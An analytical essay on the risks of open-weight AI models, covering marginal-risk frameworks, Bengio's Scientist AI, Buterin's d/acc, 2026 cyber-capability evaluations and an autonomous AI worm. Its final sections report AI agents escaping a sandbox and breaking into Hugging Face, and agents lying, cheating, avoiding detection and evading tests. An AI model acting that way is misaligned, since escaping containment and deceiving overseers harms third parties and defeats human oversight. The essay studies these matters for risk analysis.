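Arguments by analogy don't establish how much danger a particular model adds. To help answer this, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. Some of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. The table lists the framework's six steps and shows how they apply to the automated discovery of software flaws, following the group's February 2024 assessment.

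| Step | What the analyst must establish | Automated discovery of software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would attack, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How dangerous this is without open models | Attackers need one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them; attackers already have tools such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with inputs until it fails |
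| 3. Existing defences | What already protects people | Several layers of protection, defenders' own scans, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of malicious users succeeding with one; closed models are easier to monitor, but a search for flaws may be legitimate |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether defenders can adapt | Defenders can use the same models to test more code and spot attacks |
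| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the verdict needs | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models do not dramatically change the offence-defence balance |

Open models were judged to add little risk here. But using the same framework, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because users had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, some of the models ran on a phone, and safeguards were easy to get around.

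They then applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. Four, including those on biological weapons and cyberattacks, had no evidence of marginal risk. One study, for example, showed that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it does not by itself show that open models have made society less safe.

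I would put most weight on the sixth row of the table.

Bengio disputes the assumption behind the low verdict, that better models will not dramatically change the offence-defence balance. The verdict applied to the models of early 2024 and needs to be reassessed for each stronger model, which seldom happens. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. A comparison on release day also misses what users do later, such as retraining a model to weaken its safeguards, and the most advanced models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

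The choice of baseline can also hide a growing danger. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the yearly risk by 10 per cent over its previous level. No release looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. An analyst would notice the increase only by also comparing the tenth model with a world that had none of them.

### Harm without a precedent

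Kapoor and colleagues' framework relies on evidence of harm, and they did not try to use it to judge a harm that has never happened. A footnote excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios", and they concede that the framework does not cover "unknown unknowns".

They would probably answer that researchers can collect evidence before a catastrophe happens. A rogue AI would have to do particular things, such as break into computers, obtain money or get help making a pathogen, and researchers can measure how much a model helps with each. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, would also question the premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

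That answer is good if abilities grow gradually and small disasters come before large ones. It is weaker if several abilities become dangerous only in combination, because the warning may then come after the release, which nobody can reverse. The two sides also place the burden of proof differently. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence that a release adds risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) invokes the precautionary principle, under which developers should evaluate a risk before they take it if the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. With no good evidence either way, Kapoor and colleagues' standard would permit a release that the precautionary principle would delay. Precaution makes most sense for a model far more capable than any already public, since withholding one that only matches models people can already download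 protects almost nobody.

By November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who had co-written the framework, expected highly capable models to remain widely available. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they therefore wanted protections beyond alignment and non-proliferation, and called resilience the most neglected of these. They also expected society to change only as fast as people and organisations do, however fast AI improves.

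So they accept much of Bengio's premise about access but not that disaster follows from it. But the obstacles they describe do not slow everyone equally. A hospital needs budgets, approvals and staff training before it can replace vulnerable software, while a criminal with a downloaded model needs none of these. An attacker who wants to make a pathogen faces physical obstacles, so slow institutions may handicap defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology. The three researchers' demand for institutional reform is partly a response to this imbalance.

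### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin proposes a programme for that kind of resilience called d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He thinks people should speed up technologies that protect more than they threaten, rather than all technology, and prefer those that work without a central authority.

His biological examples include air filters, ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, wastewater monitoring for pathogens, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from open instructions. These would slow an epidemic whether it came from an animal, an accident or an attacker, and nobody would have to identify the culprit first. For computers, he recommends secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems and browsers that isolate programs from the user's files. His examples for information include Community Notes, which adds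 corrections to social media posts when users who normally disagree both find them helpful, and digital wallets that warn their owners about scams.

Buterin accepts more of Bengio's argument than most defenders of openness do. He writes in *My techno-optimism* that unless a world government can detect and stop every small group working on its own hardware, "someone is going to create a superintelligent AI eventually". He does not think unaided humans could match it. His long-term answer is to connect human brains to computers so that people become part of the superintelligence. This is much more speculative than defenses such as air filters.

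Critics told Buterin (2025) that building defences would take too long if superintelligence was only a few years away. In *d/acc*, he found this the most compelling objection and offered two ways to gain time. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. The second, if liability proved too weak, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies. The signatures would authorise all such chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware.

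Buterin calls both measures temporary. He estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. A pause therefore helps only if people use it to build defences, and they may not build enough. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that a small advantage in intelligence could bring a very large advantage in attack, and that destroying things has always been easier than keeping them in order. This is a reason not to assume that enough investment will always let the defenders win, though it does not show that any particular defence will fail.

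Buterin still regards concentrated control as a danger in itself. EconoTimes' December 2026 article *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that he opposes a plan for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead. He prefers open access to models, widely distributed defences and international oversight.

### Scientist AI

Bengio has meanwhile been looking for a kind of AI that would be safe even if it were much more intelligent than people. In the 2025 paper, he, Cohen and others developed the oracle he suggested in 2023 into a research plan for what they call Scientist AI.

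Developers train today's language models to imitate human writing and give answers people like, and then, increasingly, to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues think these methods can produce deception and a drive for self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain its data. One part, the world model, would generate theories that could explain the data. The other, an inference machine, would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true or that an event will happen.

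The system is supposed to keep several theories in play and weight each by its probability given the data:

*P*(harm | action) = Σ *P*(theory | data) × *P*(harm | action, theory)

Suppose an AI agent proposes changing a power station's software. One theory, with a 95 per cent probability, implies that the change is harmless. Another, with a 5 per cent probability, implies a 40 per cent chance of a blackout. The estimated risk of a blackout is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. If the operators tolerate at most 1 per cent, Scientist AI blocks the change. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would have allowed it.

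Predictions can change the world, as when a forecast influences an election. To keep Scientist AI from steering events through its predictions, its operators could ask it what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect. Its training would also be independent of its interactions with the real world, so it could not earn a better score by making its predictions come true.

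Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make this design safer, because the training has a single best solution that a larger computer can approximate more closely. But the firm guarantee applies only in the limit, and any real system will be an approximation. Somebody also has to define the harms whose probability the system estimates, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it appears impossible to write down the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case.

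To pursue the idea, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million) that September. The award shows that both governments take the plan seriously, but it isn't evidence that the plan works. Bengio told the United Nations the following week that he was still working toward AI that demonstrably remains under human control.

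### What a safe design leaves unsolved

Like the oracle, Scientist AI does not stop anyone from building an unsafe agent, and the paper admits that bad actors could make one out of Scientist AI itself. They would ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The paper proposes technical guardrails, security around the system, and law as remedies. The first two depend on control of the system, so publishing its weights would undermine them.

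A veto on dangerous actions also protects people only from agents whose operators install it. If Scientist AI prevented every accidental misalignment in the earlier example based on Bengio's poll, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 4.8 to 4.5 per cent, because there would still be a 90 per cent chance that someone gave an AI a malicious instruction. If it instead helped defenders raise their chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent, the risk would halve.

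Scientist AI's main value against a malicious builder would therefore be in defence. In 2023 Bengio replied to LeCun that defenders would first need an AI they could trust, and Scientist AI is an attempt to supply one. It could help researchers develop treatments, or check the actions that defensive agents propose. A trustworthy AI would remove one of Bengio's reasons for doubting defenders, though it would still be unclear whether they could act fast enough.

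He relies on governments for the rest. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio (2026) named catastrophic misuse, "for example by terrorists", as one of three global threats, along with concentrated power and loss of control. He asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI, shared incident reporting, and international agreements. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. The check before training matters most for proliferation, since it could stop a dangerous model before any weights existed to publish or steal.

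Support for such rules is uneven. The Korea Times reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" that same month, while the European Commission planned talks with the largest laboratories. Licences could restrict future models but cannot recall old ones. Bengio wants to impose duties on companies that host frontier systems, which would affect people who rent computers to run an open model but not those who run it on their own machines. If Buterin's five-year estimate is right, more people will be able to run such a model themselves with each generation of hardware.

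## What powerful open models have shown in 2026

In 2026 companies published open-weight models with advanced hacking skills, which a rogue AI would probably need. Their release only partly tested Bengio's argument, because nobody has published the recipe for superintelligence that he assumes.

### How far open models lag behind

Defenders benefit from any delay between the first closed model with a dangerous skill and the first open-weight model that matches it. During the delay, the closed model's developer can give security teams early access. Researchers measure the delay by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding which older closed model an open one matches, and counting the months between their releases.

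In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the most advanced models in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that each require a specific skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The second is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines in a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

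The research organisation Epoch AI instead merges about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, as described in its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). For its similar index of general ability, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark to estimate the expected score at each level of ability. This allows comparisons between models released years apart, even after the older tests have become too easy. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

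| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it equals | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Simulated company network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

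Epoch's figure comes from a different model and different tests, so it does not mean that the gap widened again over the summer. The best closed models had also jumped ahead in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch estimated that this model was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. After a jump like that, the lag grows every month until an open model reaches the same level.

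An open model that lags by only a few months can also be much less skilled. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model only four months older. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (an "exploit"), GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

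Price is no longer much of an obstacle. AISI calculates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Hardware is still an obstacle, because GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and, even at one byte per parameter, needs about 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most people who want to use it have to rent computers from companies that could in principle watch for abuse.

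None of these tests involved a real opponent. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results show how quickly skills spread but not how often an attack would succeed against a defended network.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had trained the model specifically to find software flaws, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Z.ai presented the model as an "open shield" for defenders and said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

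In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The delay is some evidence against the idea that developers will always publish as fast as they can, but two weeks adds little to a lag of several months.

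Z.ai trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. But it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the model almost without restriction.

On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model's safeguards gave little protection. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it could also help defenders.

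Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and gains if customers and governments distrust open ones, so its favourable comparison of its own safeguards with Z.ai's needs independent confirmation. The more general concern doesn't rest on Anthropic's word, because CAISI had already warned in July that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

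### Six versions of Firefox

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what an unsophisticated hacker could do with GLM-5.3. Makers of open-source software often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. During this "patch gap", someone who works out which flaw the fix repairs can attack users who don't have it yet. Until recently, doing this took a lot of time and expertise, or access to a leading closed model.

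The experiment, run for Epoch AI, covered the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours and only the information public on the release day. It successfully attacked all six. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Opening the attacker's web page would have been enough to expose the files on a Firefox user's computer. None of the companies that hosted the model for the researchers intervened.

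The $1,000 does not include preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic offline environment. Someone would have to pay for this preparation once, but could then sell or share the result. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, even though Epoch spent about $100,000 on computing for them.

Six successes out of six are also weaker evidence than they look, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional flaw, which was not yet public. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October. That fix should make many later attacks harder. Both browsers now ship updates every week, but an attacker who needs between half a day and two days can still act before the next one arrives.

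The experiment supports one part of Bengio's argument, that cheap models let many more people do something that used to take an expert. But the harm here is the theft of files from people who visit a particular page, which is far from a catastrophe for humanity. People also chose the target and would have had to attract the victims, so GLM-5.3 was a hacking tool rather than a rogue AI. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

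### The defenders' head start

LeCun argued in 2023 that defenders would have better AI than attackers, and in the spring of 2026 they did. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, who used it to look for flaws in their own and other important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

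Anthropic reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and repair software flaws, rather than on how fast they could be found. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a repair can help attackers target users who haven't installed it yet.

Some of Glasswing's success may be due to money rather than a better model. Epoch AI found that disclosures of serious flaws by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in computing credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide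 with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can find many of these flaws without such models, which lowers the marginal risk of releasing one.

The curl result suggests that maintainers who search hard enough for flaws can leave few for a strong model to find. But most software gets far less attention than curl, and the owners of old equipment may never install the fixes.

Open models have helped defenders too. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its request. Investigators often ask a model for the same things intruders do. A ban on releasing model weights would have left Hugging Face without this help.

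### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

In early autumn Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more hacking but no sudden change in the level of danger. As evidence he cited GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos and whose weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

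A wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, and people in the industry called it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a disaster. News reports described the people responding to the flaws as strained, which he took as a sign that the system was working.

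Lambert is right that the worst predictions had not come true. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. By the end of October, a model many people compared with Mythos had been free to download for two months, and public infrastructure was still running.

But two months without a catastrophe are good evidence only against predictions that disaster would follow almost at once. The chance of getting through two months without one would be about 98 per cent even if the yearly risk were 10 per cent, and almost 100 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent, so the absence of a catastrophe barely helps to distinguish between these risks.

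GLM-5.3 may also be a poor stand-in for Mythos. On Epoch's index, it had probably not caught up with Mythos Preview, because a lag of 6 to 7 months from August goes back to January or February, before Anthropic announced that model. Glasswing's partners had already been looking for flaws for more than four months when GLM-5.3 became public. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before defenders could do that work. The autumn of 2026 therefore shows how the world copes with a strong open model after defenders have had a head start, whereas Lambert's claim was about a world in which they had none.

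A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model at the level of Mythos 5 on their desk by improving the security of public and private computer systems. Even if bad actors will eventually get such models, the months of delay still matter, because defenders can use that time to fix their systems.

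### No known deliberate release

By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public record from 2025 or 2026 of anyone deliberately releasing a destructive autonomous AI, or of malware run by a language model spreading itself outside laboratories. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since failed attempts may go unnoticed and victims may not realise that an AI attacked them. ChaosGPT, a program that somebody told to destroy humanity in 2023, is still the clearest example of an attempt.

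Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Someone who attacks a government usually has a goal, such as stealing secrets or causing disruption at a chosen moment, and so has a reason to keep the agents under control. The danger in Bengio's argument comes from people who want to lose control of an AI or don't mind if they do.

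In the laboratory, researchers have come closer to building a self-sustaining destructive AI. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, malware that copies itself from one computer to the next. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on flaws chosen in advance, so repairing those flaws stopped them. Their worm uses an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each computer it reaches, and runs the model on computers it has already taken over. Goldman (2026) reports that it exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week without human involvement.

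No developer could stop this worm, because it carries its own model and steals its computing power, whereas OpenAI could have stopped ChaosGPT by closing an account. The worm would keep running even if its author lost interest or came to regret it. That makes it more relevant to Bengio's argument than the Firefox experiment. But it ran on a simulated network, and real administrators can disconnect infected machines. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* reports that not all experts see cause for panic. To be a rogue AI in Bengio's sense, a worm would also have to endanger a large part of humanity, for example by disabling power and hospitals in many countries for a long time.

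Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, on 15 October. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and look for the causes. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major one may occur.

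These predictions are welcome because few people in this dispute make predictions that events could prove wrong. But they describe how an attack would happen, so several more years without one would not refute them. An attack that fitted them also might not involve a rogue AI, because terrorists could use a chatbot's advice and do everything else themselves.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

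In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to do harm. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Anthropic and independent security researchers revealed similar escapes that summer. The Hugging Face incident is evidence about loss of control more than about proliferation, because it required neither a malicious person nor publicly available instructions.

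Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, called the recent incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Two days later, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he suggested that this behaviour comes from training methods that he and his colleagues had already criticised in their paper on Scientist AI. His hypothesis is that these methods produce agents that seek any route to their goal, including cheating, avoiding detection and cooperating with other agents. He expects the behaviour to become more severe as agents become more capable, but writes that it "is not inevitable" and that governance and different training methods could correct it.

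LeCun told Fortune on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He called the break-in "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

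The two explanations are compatible. An agent can break into another company's computers while pursuing exactly the task it was given, if its training rewarded results and its instructions didn't rule out break-ins. A better sandbox might have stopped the agents in July, as LeCun believes. Bengio worries about later agents, which will be better at finding flaws in a sandbox.

LeCun's criticism of the laboratories also weakens his 2023 argument that engineers would keep new systems in a closed environment until they were safe. If some of the richest AI companies build leaky sandboxes, many of the people who download a capable agent will build worse ones or none. Some of them could cause serious harm by accident, so counting only malicious people would underestimate the danger from open models.
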